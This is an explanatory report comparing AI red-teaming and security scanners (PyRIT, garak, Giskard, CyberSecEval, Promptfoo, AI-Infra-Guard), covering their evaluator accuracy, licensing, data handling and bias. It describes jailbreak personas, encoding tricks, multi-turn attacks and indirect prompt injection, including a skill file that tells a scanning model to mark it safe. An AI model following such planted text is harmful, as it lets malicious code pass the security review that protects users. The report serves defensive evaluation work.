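According to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the company provides the service's starting prompts, an attacking model it trained for the purpose, and the evaluators. PyRIT provides ways to disguise the prompts, such as base64 or reversed text, and the multi-turn strategies. Customers therefore do not have to find a model that will generate attacks. Microsoft says on its community site that it keeps its model inside Azure to prevent other uses, so customers cannot run it elsewhere.

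In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) extended the service to risks specific to agents: leaking sensitive data, taking prohibited actions and straying from the assigned task. These tests check tool outputs as well as the agent's replies, which the Alliance found the free toolkit did not do. But they run only in Microsoft's cloud, on agents that customers host in Foundry, and only with Azure tools. They do not cover agents that control a web browser or call functions written by their developers. The shop could therefore use the tests only if it had built its agent on Microsoft's platform with Microsoft's tools.

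The data leakage test gives the agent invented records and searches for leaks by their format. That should work for a card number, but it could miss a medical condition the agent describes in its own words. Documentation from late 2025 describes this test as single-turn and English-only. A newer guide, Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*, explains how to set the number of turns and schedule repeat scans after launch. Microsoft acknowledges that its evaluators, which are generative models, can raise false alarms, and advises customers to review results before acting on them.

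### Four scanners against four models

In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues tested PyRIT alongside garak, Giskard and CyberSecEval. They work for Fujitsu, which has its own commercial interest in AI security. They called their study the first hands-on comparison of such tools.

Giskard tailors its tests to the application. The user describes what the application is for, and a language model turns the description into requirements. For the shop, one requirement might be that the agent never discusses another customer's order. A second model writes attacks aimed at those requirements, and a third judges the replies. Giskard also had a fixed set of 35 prompt-injection attacks.

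CyberSecEval, from Meta, mainly tests models that write code. One test gives the model the ten lines before a known security flaw in a real program and checks whether the model reproduces the flaw. Another prompts the model to write the flawed code from a plain-language description. CyberSecEval then searches the output for insecure patterns, using rules written by Meta's security experts. It also includes prompt-injection attacks, but most of the suite would be irrelevant to a customer-service agent.

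The four tools supplied about 5,500 prompts, of which garak contributed 3,947. The researchers sorted the attacks into broad categories so that they could compare them. These are the attack success rates that each tool's own evaluators reported for jailbreaks, with PyRIT's multi-turn attacks left out:

| Tool | Prompts | Command-R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
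| CyberSecEval | 251 | 50.9% | 45% | 47% | 48.6% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30.04% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 56.66% | 10% | 17.78% | 7.78% |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable, because each tool sent different prompts and applied its own definition of success. garak's rate against GPT-4o is therefore not evidence that it is six times better than PyRIT at breaking the model. The researchers defined the "jailbreak" category themselves, and it put garak's DAN personas and encoded messages together with CyberSecEval's prompt injections. A tool's rate also depends on its mix of attacks. garak's developers could raise its rate, but make it a worse scanner, by deleting every probe that rarely works.

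The evaluators alone could produce a gap of this size. If p is the true share of attacks that succeed, R is the evaluator's recall and F is its false positive rate, then

reported ASR = pR + (1 − p)F

Suppose that 30% of attacks really succeed. An evaluator with a recall of 65% and a false positive rate of 5% would report 23%. One with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 40% would report 56.5%. (The numbers are invented, but neither evaluator would be unusually bad by the standards of these tools.)

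The comparison put PyRIT at a particular disadvantage. Some of its attacks, and some of Giskard's, came only as instructions, so the researchers had to build them, and the 9% partly reflects how well they did so. They also left out the features that let a person guide PyRIT's attacks, although Microsoft designed the tool for an expert to direct.

Even the tools' ranking by attack success rate changes with the target. Giskard's rate was seven times PyRIT's on Command-R but lower than PyRIT's on Mistral Small and GPT-4o, and CyberSecEval had a higher rate than garak on Llama 3. The data do not support Brokman and colleagues' claim, based on success rates, that garak's attacks are the highest in quality, but do show that garak had by far the largest ready-made collection.

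### What the evaluators got wrong

More usefully, the researchers tested the evaluators by labelling 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and comparing their labels with the scanners' verdicts. In the worst case, garak's evaluators missed 37% of successful attacks.

The researchers kept only replies with a clear outcome in the hand-labelled set. This is a reasonable way to get trustworthy labels, but it probably made the evaluators' job easier than it is in practice. Real scans also produce half-refusals and vague answers, and evaluators are likely to do worse on those.

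The researchers judged PyRIT's evaluators the most reliable based on their average margins of error, but that ranking is doubtful. The paper lists a 0.01% margin for PyRIT on Command-R jailbreaks, yet the researchers labelled only 120 of PyRIT's single-turn attacks, and one mistake in 120 is 0.8%. Some entries may be proportions printed as percentages, so 0.2% could mean 20%.

In one garak test, the attack tried to make the target adopt a persona called ANTI-DAN. The target began its reply with "ANTI-DAN here!", but the evaluator checked for "ANTI-DAN:" with a colon and recorded a failed attack. The researchers count this as a missed success, and the target did adopt the persona. But its reply was harmless and promised "the utmost caution and safety". A team concerned only with dangerous output might reasonably accept garak's result, even though it was due to the missing colon.

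One Giskard test produced the opposite error. The attack was a request for instructions on hacking a school's computer system, and the target refused. But the model that writes Giskard's requirements had generated a requirement that the application let users report problems, even though the assistant was described as working without outside mechanisms. The evaluator found no reporting mechanism and marked the refusal as a security failure. Tailoring tests to an application is a good idea, but each additional model can introduce errors.

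Giskard and PyRIT prompt their evaluators to explain each decision, so a user could have found the cause of that mistake. CyberSecEval gave no explanation when it passed a reply containing code to help criminals hide their control servers, and the researchers could not tell why the reply had passed.

### A minimum standard for scanners

Brokman and colleagues propose that regulators set quality standards for scanners, starting with the evaluator. A scanner would not qualify as a test for a group of vulnerabilities if its evaluator fell below a certain accuracy for that group, even if the scanner had plenty of relevant attacks. They also suggest a shared platform where developers could upload their scanners and compare them on tests that change as attacks change.

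Setting the standard separately for each group is sensible because garak's evaluators vary so much from one kind of attack to another. A scanner could qualify for data leaks but fail for malware. Accuracy is the wrong measure because if only five of 100 attacks succeed, an evaluator that labels every attack "failed" is 95% accurate but misses all five. A standard would need separate thresholds for recall and the false positive rate. The paper does not propose a specific threshold.

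PyRIT would be awkward to certify because users choose the model that does the scoring and can rewrite its instructions. A certificate would have to specify the model and the instructions, and it would lapse when either changed. Developers might also tune their evaluators to a public set of labelled replies, much as model developers can train against garak's public prompts. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping some of the replies secret and replacing them regularly, but somebody would have to pay for the labelling.

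### The tools since 2024

The Fujitsu researchers tested a development build of PyRIT 0.2.2, which did not produce a report. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes a command-line scanner, available by 2025, that runs attacks from a configuration file, so users no longer have to write Python for every test. The browser interface and ready-made scenarios have since made PyRIT easier to start using. The researchers considered PyRIT the most do-it-yourself of the four tools and CyberSecEval the most ready to use, while garak had the largest prepared set of tests. These differences are smaller now that PyRIT has prepared tests and garak has an attacking model that adapts to an agent's replies.

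Giskard has also changed, and its *Scan API* describes a package with one ready-made scan for vulnerabilities and another for quality, plus a bridge for running other developers' scanners.

In later evaluations, Erez and colleagues examined only garak, and the Cloud Security Alliance examined only PyRIT. Neither repeated the four-way comparison, so their results can't be used to update the 2024 figures for GPT-4o, which were 55% from garak and 9% from PyRIT.

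## Promptfoo: an independent test tool bought by OpenAI

Promptfoo is meant for developers building AI applications rather than specialist red teams. As with Giskard, the user describes the application in ordinary language, and a language model writes attacks to fit. Brokman and colleagues did not include Promptfoo in their 2024 comparison, but *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* now counts it among the most widely adopted tools of its kind. An independent company built Promptfoo and used it to test models from many developers, including OpenAI, which agreed to buy the company in March 2026.

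### From a description to a set of attacks

The user sets up a scan in a configuration file. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes the file's four main parts: the target, the application's purpose, plugins and strategies. A plugin generates attacks of one type, much like a garak probe. A strategy changes how those attacks reach the target, for example by spreading them over a conversation.

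A file for the online shop might look like this. It follows the pattern of a sample for a customer-service agent, DagsHub's *promptfooconfig.yaml*.

```yaml
targets:
  - id: file://shop_agent.py
    label: shop-agent
redteam:
  purpose: >
    Customer-service agent for an online shop. Customers may
    see their own orders and get refunds of up to $50.
  numTests: 5
  plugins:
    - bola
    - id: policy
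      config:
        policy: Never reveal another customer's address.
  strategies:
    - jailbreak:hydra
```

The target is a small script that passes messages to the shop's agent. "bola" stands for "broken object level authorization", a flaw that lets one user open another user's records. The policy plugin tests a rule that the shop's developers wrote. numTests sets the number of attacks per plugin to five. Hydra is a multi-turn strategy that adapts to the target's replies.

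Like PyRIT, Promptfoo uses one model to write the attacks and another, called the grader, to mark the replies, according to *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) by the security company NVISO. For the shop, the attacking model might pose as someone who sent a gift and wants to check the address on the recipient's own order.

The purpose line has a large effect on the scan. If the developers forget to mention that the agent can also send email, the scan may never include attacks that misuse that tool. Developers can similarly correct the grader by adding instructions for a particular plugin. For example, the shop could tell it that the agent is allowed to read customers their own address.

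In the AppSec Santa directory entry *Promptfoo*, Cankurt writes that the tool tests for more than 50 types of vulnerability. Cankurt recommends garak to teams that want only security attacks, because it covers attack techniques in more depth, and Promptfoo to teams that also want to compare prompts and check the quality of ordinary answers.

### The sale

Ian Webster began Promptfoo as a nights-and-weekends project while leading the language-model engineering team at the chat service Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. In 2024 Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it. They raised about $23 million, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites an estimate that the company was worth $86 million in July 2025.

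At that point Promptfoo reported more than 125,000 developers as users. Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that by the time of the sale it had more than 350,000, of whom 130,000 were active each month, and the company had grown to 23 people. These are the company's own counts.

On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo and did not disclose the price. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents.

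In its announcement, OpenAI promised to "continue building the open-source project", but did not mention the licence or other companies' models. The Next Web reports that OpenAI promised in a post on X to keep the current licence. Promptfoo's founders wrote that it would "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". None of these statements has an end date or a means of enforcement, and the founders were about to become OpenAI employees.

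### Since the sale

The deal appears to have closed quickly. Promptfoo announced that it had joined OpenAI in a repository notice dated 16 March 2026, and a later version describes it as "now part of OpenAI". Neither company seems to have published a formal closing notice, so the exact date is uncertain.

So far, the public record is consistent with the promises. The repository still carries the MIT licence. Snyk's *promptfoo vulnerabilities* lists seven releases between 3 February and 6 March and three between 9 and 24 March, followed by a gap of at least 15 days. Cankurt's list includes later releases, one adding Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, another adding OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a third updating the connection to Anthropic's software for building agents. This resembles the pattern before the sale, when Promptfoo's *Release Notes* for November 2025 announced support for new models from Anthropic,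 Google and OpenAI.

Cankurt still described the project's future as "unclear" in November 2026. That seems too gloomy a description of the first few months, but a reasonable forecast.

OpenAI also has a new reason to keep maintaining the free tool. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its own product for testing models, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. Customers who follow that advice will depend on the open-source program.

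OpenAI now also has a paid alternative. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed service for enterprise customers and directs everyone else to Promptfoo. If the two products compete for engineers' time, OpenAI has a reason to favor the managed one, because it has the paying customers.

### What the MIT licence protects

Promptfoo's MIT licence, like garak's Apache 2.0, lets anyone reuse the code, even commercially. OpenAI cannot withdraw that permission from versions it has already published. If it abandoned the project, another group could copy the latest release and continue developing it under a new name, which programmers call forking.

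The fork would include the command-line program, the report viewer, the connections to different companies' models and every attack whose code is in the repository. It would not include the service that writes many of the attacks, which runs on Promptfoo's own servers, because the licence covers published code and does not oblige anyone to run a server. The licence also does not oblige OpenAI to release future work under the same terms, and it gives users no say in the roadmap. OpenAI could keep the free program under MIT and put every new attack into the paid service without breaking the licence.

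OpenAI can also set conditions on a service that it could not set on MIT-licensed code. For example, it bars customers of the managed service from analysing or reporting vulnerabilities in third-party code without its written permission.

A fork would also need people to maintain it. TinyFish, an AI company that published a critical commentary on the sale, argues that the code is easy to copy but that it would be hard to bring the project's 248 contributors and large corporate users over to a fork. That is probably right for a general-purpose fork, but a smaller one that maintained only the graders and a fixed set of attacks would need far less work.

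### What a scan sends to Promptfoo

For security scans, Promptfoo's servers write the attacks and grade the results by default, unless the user has supplied an OpenAI key or signed in with a ChatGPT account, according to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*. The repository advertises that evaluations run "100% locally" and that prompts "never leave your machine", but this describes ordinary quality tests, and even those send prompts to whichever company hosts the model.

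| Function | What Promptfoo's servers receive |
|---|---|
| Writing attacks | The application's purpose, plugin settings and the user's email address |
| Grading replies | The attack, the target's reply and the grading criteria |
| Creating poisoned documents | The full documents and the goal of the attack |
| Setting up a target through Promptfoo's forms | Example requests, the target's address and any login details the user typed in |
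| Usage statistics | Commands and types of test, plus the user's email address if the program has it |

The purpose alone can be sensitive, because a good description of the shop's agent shows what it can do with customers' money and where its limits are. Grading reveals more, since it includes the attacks that worked. Promptfoo does not send model weights, or login keys stored in the usual place on the user's machine, and the usage statistics leave out prompts and replies.

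Promptfoo's documentation is not entirely consistent on these points. Its *Frequently asked questions* describes hosted attack writing and grading as features that users "opt into", but they are the default for anyone without a key. The same page states that Promptfoo does not collect personal information through product analytics, but *Telemetry* lists the user's email address among the data that may be sent with each event.

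Supplying an OpenAI key moves most of the attack writing and grading to the user's own OpenAI account, and signing in with ChatGPT has a similar effect. Since the sale, these default options all send this work to either OpenAI or a company it owns. Users can choose a different grader, and Promptfoo's own example uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

### The monthly limit

Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists a limit of 10,000 probes a month for the free version. A probe in Promptfoo is a single request to the target, which differs from garak's use of the term. Calls that write attacks or grade replies do not count toward the limit.

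Multi-turn attacks use up the allowance quickly. If the shop runs 40 plugins with five attacks each, and every attack takes ten turns, one scan would use 2,000 probes, so the shop could run five scans a month. That is enough to scan before each release but not after every change to the software.

Promptfoo justifies the limit by the cost of running models for its users. But according to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, the limit also applies to people who pay for their own models or run them on their own computers, even though Promptfoo does not bear that cost. Users who reach the limit see a warning or, in some cases, an error that stops further use of the hosted service. Because the program is open source, anyone could remove the counter in a fork, but Promptfoo could still block the fork's requests to its servers.

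### Running it locally

Promptfoo's documentation gives enough detail to work out a procedure for keeping a scan in-house:

1. Choose models on the user's own machines to write the attacks and grade the replies. The target must be local too, or the prompts will still go to its provider.
2. Set PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REMOTE_GENERATION to true, and switch off usage statistics, update checks and sharing.
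3. Remove plugins and strategies that work only through Promptfoo's servers, and avoid its forms for setting up and testing targets.
4. Block outgoing connections at the network level. Promptfoo warns that its settings are not a firewall.

The third step removes the server-only plugins, including those for harmful content, bias, and medical and financial applications. It also removes the indirect prompt injection plugin, so the shop could not use it to test whether its agent obeys hidden text in a customer's email. In the example file, bola and Hydra both need the servers, which leaves only the policy test and its five single messages.

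Companies that want every plugin without sending data out can buy the on-premise enterprise version. Promptfoo is therefore an open-core product, and some of its most useful attacks are fully private only in the paid version. A clean result from a free local scan means less than one from the default scan, even if both scans used the same version of the program.

### Could the tool favour OpenAI's models?

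Companies use tools like Promptfoo to decide which model to build on. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications* shows how to run one set of attacks on GPT, Claude and Llama side by side. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo and also sells GPT, one of the models being compared. TinyFish calls Promptfoo's neutrality "the product" and notes that OpenAI has announced no separation between the open-source project and its own enterprise platform.

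Promptfoo's grader could favour OpenAI's models without anyone intending it. TinyFish reports that the default grader runs on GPT-5, which may recognise refusals more easily when they are phrased the way OpenAI's models phrase them. If so, the bias could predate the sale, and the change of owner would only make a fix less likely.

Training is a more plausible route than deliberate sabotage.

The founders plan to integrate Promptfoo's technology "within the model and infrastructure layers" at OpenAI. If OpenAI trains its models to resist the attacks that Promptfoo's servers generate, those models will do better in Promptfoo scans. Some of the improvement would be real, but the scans would overstate it if the models had learned to resist Promptfoo's attacks in particular. Competitors do not have the same access to the hosted attack generator for training their own models.

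OpenAI could also learn about competitors' models from Promptfoo scans. When a company uses the default settings to scan an application built on Claude, the tool sends successful attacks on Claude to servers that OpenAI's subsidiary runs. Nothing in the public record shows OpenAI using such data to study a competitor.

The main reply to these worries is that users can check the tool themselves. The code is public, results stay on the user's machine by default, and anyone can read the attacks. Since December 2025, the interface has also shown the grader's full instructions, and exported results include the grader's reasons. According to the company's website, teams at Anthropic and Google use Promptfoo, and they have the skill to notice unfair treatment and a motive to look for it.

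This works well against crude bias, such as a rule in the code that marks Claude more harshly, but less well against subtler kinds. The model that writes the hosted attacks is not in the repository, so users can see its output but not how OpenAI has tuned it. A grader that wrongly fails an extra three replies in a hundred from one company's models would look normal to someone reading the verdicts one at a time, so it takes an experiment to find that sort of error.

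### A test for bias

A higher attack success rate for Claude than for GPT would not show bias, because Claude might really be easier to attack in that application. The experiment has to separate the behaviour of the models from the behaviour of the tool, and it could do so by holding the attacks and replies fixed:

1. Take a set of attacks that somebody saved before 9 March 2026. Installing an old version of Promptfoo is not enough, since its hosted plugins would presumably call today's servers.
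2. Send the attacks to fixed versions of models from OpenAI and several competitors. Store the replies and remove anything that identifies the model.
3. Have the pre-sale grader and the current one mark the same replies, along with graders from other companies.
4. Ask people to label a random sample without seeing any of the verdicts.

According to Promptfoo's instructions on SkillsMP, a site that lists agent skills, the command "redteam eval" reuses a saved set of attacks, whereas "redteam run --force" writes new ones. To send every model the same attacks, testers should use single messages, because Hydra chooses each message in response to the model's last reply.

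For each group of models, let the grader's error be the attack success rate it reports minus the rate according to the human labels. The bias, B, is then

B = (error on competitors' models) − (error on OpenAI's models)

A positive B means that the grader exaggerates competitors' failures relative to OpenAI's. These figures are invented:

| | OpenAI's models | Competitors' models | B |
|---|---|---|---|
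| Human labels | 10% | 14% | |
| Pre-sale grader | 12% | 16% | 0 points |
| Current grader | 11% | 19% | 4 points |

The pre-sale grader is too strict by two points with every vendor's models, so its error doesn't favor any vendor. The current grader is too strict by one point with OpenAI's models and by five with other vendors' models.

Subtracting one grader's B from the other's cancels out the human labels, so a researcher could detect the four-point change without them. The researcher would still need the labels to interpret the change, because one of the same size could also mean that the new grader had corrected an old bias in OpenAI's favour.

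The sample would have to be fairly large. If the two graders disagreed on 5% of replies in each group, 1,000 replies per group would give a margin of error of about two points on the change. With 100 per group, the margin would be about six points, and a four-point shift could easily be due to chance.

Using several graders helps to show whether any bias is specific to OpenAI. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method in which several models judge each reply and the framework measures how much they agree. If Anthropic's grader favoured Claude as much as OpenAI's favoured GPT, the remedy would be to stop using any developer's model as the only judge of its own products. Even if the graders agreed, they could all be wrong, because language models can share mistakes.

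To detect bias in how Promptfoo writes new attacks, a researcher would need to run both attacks saved from before the sale and new ones on the same fixed models, then check whether the gap between companies' results is wider on the new attacks. The saved attacks alone cannot reveal this bias. A simpler test can check for the effect of training. If OpenAI's newest models beat competitors' models on Promptfoo's attacks but not on comparable attacks from garak or PyRIT, OpenAI's models have probably learned Promptfoo's style.

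No one appears to have published such a before-and-after test. The closest precedent is the garak study by Erez and colleagues, who ran different evaluators on the same replies, but they measured accuracy and did not test whether an evaluator favoured its maker's models. There is therefore no good evidence either way on whether Promptfoo favours OpenAI.

The pre-sale grader is the hardest part to obtain if it ran on Promptfoo's servers and OpenAI has since changed it. Old scan results could replace it. Promptfoo stores results locally by default, so companies that scanned several developers' models before March 2026 may still have the attacks, replies and original verdicts. They could submit the same replies to the current grader and compare the verdicts.

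## Tencent AI-Infra-Guard: results that depend on the user's chosen model

Promptfoo picks a grader for users who do not choose one, but Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard relies on a language model that the user supplies. In the developers' own tests, the tool flagged between 1.20% and 18.67% of harmless agent skills, depending on the model.

Tencent's Zhuque Lab, a security research group founded in 2019, develops AI-Infra-Guard and releases it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its three main functions are matching running services against more than 1,600 known vulnerabilities, inspecting MCP servers and agent skills with a language model, and running jailbreak tests. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists version 4.6.9, released on 5 November. Tencent also hosts an invitation-only Pro version with extra features.

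### Matching services against known flaws

A company that runs a model on its own machines needs software to serve it, such as Ollama or vLLM. When researchers find a flaw in such software, they usually publish it under an identifier called a CVE, along with the affected versions. To check for these flaws, the online shop's engineers would enter the network address of their model server. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, the developers' technical report, describe the steps that follow:

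1. The tool requests pages from the server and compares the replies with stored fingerprints. It recognises Dify, a platform for building agents, by its page title or its icon.
2. It sends another request to find out which version is running.
3. It compares the version with its rules. If a rule covers everything below 0.8.0 and the server runs 0.7.2, the tool reports the flaw.

Determining that version 0.7.2 is below 0.8.0 requires no judgement about intent and no language model, so the user's choice of model cannot change the result. In the Help Net Security article *AI-Infra-Guard*, Zorz (2026) quotes the developers as saying that the false positive rate here is "purely a function of fingerprint accuracy".

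AI-Infra-Guard can also raise false alarms about software it has identified correctly. If it cannot read the version, it reports every flaw on record for that product, so a fully updated server could trigger a long list of warnings. Yang and colleagues defend this as a way to avoid missing anything. In June 2026, 87 of the tool's 1,443 rules also had no version condition, so they applied to any version of the product.

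Irregular version names can cause the opposite error. The tool treats the label "latest" as higher than any version number, so a server that reports its version as "latest" would pass every check for outdated software, even if nobody had updated it for a year.

A few rules test for the problem itself. One requests the addresses where AI agents often keep their configuration files and reports a leak only if the server returns a properly formatted file. Yang and colleagues call such a match "close to proof".

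### Judging what a skill is for

Version numbers don't help with a new skill that nobody has examined. The scanner has to determine what the skill does and whether that fits its stated purpose, because the same action can be innocent in one skill and theft in another. Yang and colleagues give the example of reading a .env file, which often contains passwords and keys. A skill for managing configurations may need to do this, but an unrelated utility probably does not.

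Fixed rules handle such cases badly. According to *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), the maintainers of a library of skills for researchers found that some scanner rules systematically raised false alarms about skills that read their own access key and called their own service. The shop's courier skill would do both every time it booked a delivery.

AI-Infra-Guard checks a skill without running it. It first lists the skill's files and searches them for warning signs, such as commands that download a program and immediately run it. It passes any it finds to the language model as clues. The model then reads the files, decodes any disguised text, and compares what the skill does with what it claims to do. It labels the skill normal, suspicious or malicious.

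For an MCP server, the model reads the source code if the user has it. Otherwise, AI-Infra-Guard connects to the live server, calls the server's tools with test inputs and examines the responses.

The model's instructions, written in ordinary language, each describe a type of flaw and list circumstances in which the model should not report it. Yang and colleagues devote much of the instructions to these exclusions because they consider over-reporting the main failing of language models in this job. *Agent Smith in Action* describes its own MCP scanner and provides evidence that supports this emphasis. Removing that scanner's filters raised the number of reports from 150 to 519 and lowered precision from 83% to 32%, although the extra reports included 44 real problems that the filters had excluded.

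In September 2025, *When MCP Servers Attack* independently tested AI-Infra-Guard, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its model, on malicious servers that the researchers had generated, ten for each type of attack. The tool caught all ten servers with malicious code in the routines that supply data, four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions, and none of the ten that gave misleading descriptions of their data. Both the tool and the model have since been superseded, so these are not current detection rates, but the variation between attack types is a reason not to rely on a single overall figure.

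### Jailbreak tests

The jailbreak function works much like PyRIT, with one model attacking and another judging. Yang and colleagues count about 7,200 harmful prompts in 16 datasets and roughly 70 ways to encode or disguise them. In the tool's version of Crescendo, the attacker can go back to an earlier point in the conversation after a refusal and try a different continuation.

AI-Infra-Guard also lets users choose the judging model. The resulting attack success rates, which Yang and colleagues describe as comparable across targets, are comparable only if the user keeps the same judge, prompts and attacks for every target. Changing garak's evaluators alone changed its verdicts on identical replies.

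A related module attacks complete agents and avoids some of the guesswork in garak's Agent Breaker. To test whether an attacker can make an agent fetch an outside web page, the module uses a page containing a known token and reports a weakness only if the token appears in the agent's reply. A program can check for the token without interpreting the reply. An improper refund produces no such token, so the shop would still depend on a model to interpret the conversation.

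### Nine models on SkillTrustBench

The false positive rates come from SkillTrustBench, a collection of 5,520 labelled skills. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) credits the benchmark to the lab and Wu Baoyuan's research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, so Tencent helped build the benchmark used to test its own scanner. The builders started with 62,652 real skills, removed unsuitable ones, selected a balanced sample and inserted attacks into some of them. They wanted the benchmark to include harmless skills that look dangerous, such as official installers that download and run a script, because a scanner that flags every risky command would otherwise score well.

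The public scores cover a tenth of the collection. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, this subset has 556 skills: 285 malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. The scoring counts both malicious and suspicious skills as problems, so recall covers those 390 skills and the false positive rate covers the 166 normal ones.

Yang and colleagues ran the same scanner with nine different models. These are five of the results, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

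| Model | Normal skills flagged | False positive rate | Risky skills missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 of 166 | 1.20% | 14 of 390 | 96.41% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 5 of 166 | 3.01% | 15 of 390 | 96.15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 166 | 6.63% | 1 of 390 | 99.74% |
| Mimo v2.5 | 11 of 166 | 6.63% | 20 of 390 | 94.87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 of 166 | 18.67% | 4 of 390 | 98.97% |

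GPT-5.5 caught ten more risky skills than Gemini 3.5 Flash but raised 29 more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 is a better choice than GPT-5.5 because it missed fewer risky skills and raised about a third as many false alarms. Mimo v2.5 raised as many false alarms as Claude and missed 20 times as many risky skills.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a better underlying model improves detection without any change to the instructions. GPT-5.5 ranked last on the combined score, so it is risky to assume that any strong general model will do well, since a capable model can still raise too many false alarms. The instructions may also suit some models better than others. The published rates apply only to the nine models tested, and a team that uses a different one needs to measure its performance.

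With only 166 normal skills, the rates are also imprecise. Two false alarms give a rate of 1.20%, but the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Thirty-one false alarms would fit a true rate of about 13% to 25%. The gap between the two models is still too large to be chance.

Results on the subset may not carry over to the full collection either. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) tested their own skill scanner on both and found a false positive rate of 4.22% on the subset and 7.06% on all 5,520 skills. Chance could explain the difference, since the scanner wrongly flagged only seven skills in the subset. Skills from entirely different sources can be much harder to classify. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), no detector combined high recall with a low false positive rate on sources kept out of training. AI-Infra-Guard was not tested in that comparison, so its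 performance on such skills remains unknown.

### When malicious skills are rare

Risky skills make up 70% of the benchmark subset but are probably much rarer among the skills a company considers installing, so precision will be lower there.

Take the same mix as in the earlier marketplace example, 1,000 skills of which 20 are malicious, and assume that the scanner's recall is 90% with either model. It then catches 18 malicious skills and misses two. The rest depends on the false positive rate:

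| | Rate of 1.20% | Rate of 18.67% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 12 | 183 |
| Total flags | 30 | 201 |
| Precision | 60% | 9% |

If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each flag, reviewing the first scan takes five hours and reviewing the second takes more than 33, to find the same 18 malicious skills. In practice, the engineer might find fewer in the second scan, because people tend to stop reading carefully after dismissing 50 false alarms in a row.

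In general, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

At 90% recall and the high false positive rate, more than 17% of skills would have to be malicious for most flags to be correct. At the low rate, the threshold is about 1.3%. The share of malicious skills in public registries may be below both thresholds. In the data behind *ClawHub Security Signals*, the registry had labelled only 0.3% of skills malicious. That is likely an undercount, but if it were the true share, precision would be about 19% at the low rate and 1.5% at the high one.

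On the benchmark, by contrast, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 92.57%, because 386 of its 417 flags were on risky skills.

Zorz correctly describes the low false positive rate as about one clean skill in eighty. But Zorz treats the high rate, 18.67%, as the share of flags that are wrong, writing that "close to one flag in five is a waste of somebody's afternoon". That rate is the share of clean skills that were flagged. On the benchmark, 31 of 417 flags were false, or about one in 13. In the shop's scan, 183 of 201 flags would be false, or more than nine in ten.

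The best model for the shop therefore depends on how much each kind of mistake matters to it. If the benchmark rates held for its 1,000 skills, Claude Opus 4.6 would raise about 53 more false alarms than Gemini 3.5 Flash and catch, on average, less than one extra malicious skill. That is roughly 80 extra false alarms per extra catch. A bank might accept that ratio for a skill that handles transfers, but a marketplace that checks thousands of uploads a day probably could not.

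### Files that give the scanner instructions

The language model inspects a skill by reading its text, which an attacker may have written. This exposes the scanner to indirect prompt injection, the same attack that threatens the shop's agent. A malicious returns skill could include a note claiming that the security team has already approved it and telling the reviewer to record it as normal and finish. If the model follows these instructions, the engineers receive a clean report and install the skill.

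An ordinary virus scanner can have bugs, but persuasive text won't make it ignore a match. A language model is flexible enough to recognise a legitimate reason for reading a password file, so it can also accept a false one. A plausible explanation in the documentation may be enough to mislead it, even if the attacker gives it no instructions.

Version 4.1.9, released in May 2026, added defenses against these attacks. The developers told Zorz that the tool now puts file contents and tool responses in a separate, clearly marked block of the prompt and tells the model to treat that block as data. Yang and colleagues also report that the surrounding program does not let text in a file add tasks or end the scan, and that it blocks attempts to read files outside the folder being scanned.

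These measures limit what a hijacked model can do, but they do not prevent a file from hijacking it. The model's output determines when a stage ends and what gets reported, so the note about the security team could still make it stop early. The marked block also reaches the model through the same channel as its instructions, which NIST identified as the root weakness behind prompt injection.

The developers say the change reduces simple and moderately sophisticated attacks "significantly", without giving a figure, and call it "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". An outside tester could measure the effect by scanning a set of malicious skills with and without added text saying they are safe, then comparing recall. The tester would need to repeat this for each model, since such text misleads some models more easily than others.

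Attackers could also hide code in compiled Python files. OSV's *CVE-2026-84809* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that AI-Infra-Guard's skill scanner skipped these files, so a skill could pair harmless source code with a malicious compiled version and receive a safe verdict. The entry appeared in September and links to a fix. In June, Tencent Zhuque Lab had listed the failure to decompile such files as a weakness of other scanners.

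Other skill scanners have similar problems. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that the security firm got malicious skills past several of them, usually with less than an hour's work per skill. Adversa AI, which sells competing security products, got a malicious skill past all eight open-source scanners it tried. One of the eight failed because it could take instructions from the file it was scanning.

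### A scanner without a login

AI-Infra-Guard runs as a web service, and anyone who can reach its address can use it. Tencent warns in its documentation that the platform "currently lacks an authentication mechanism" and should not be on a public network. Agent Security Index still listed this limitation in November 2026. The developers told Zorz that they designed the tool for a single operator, and that users who need access control should put a password-protected web server in front of it or allow only certain addresses, and also use a firewall.

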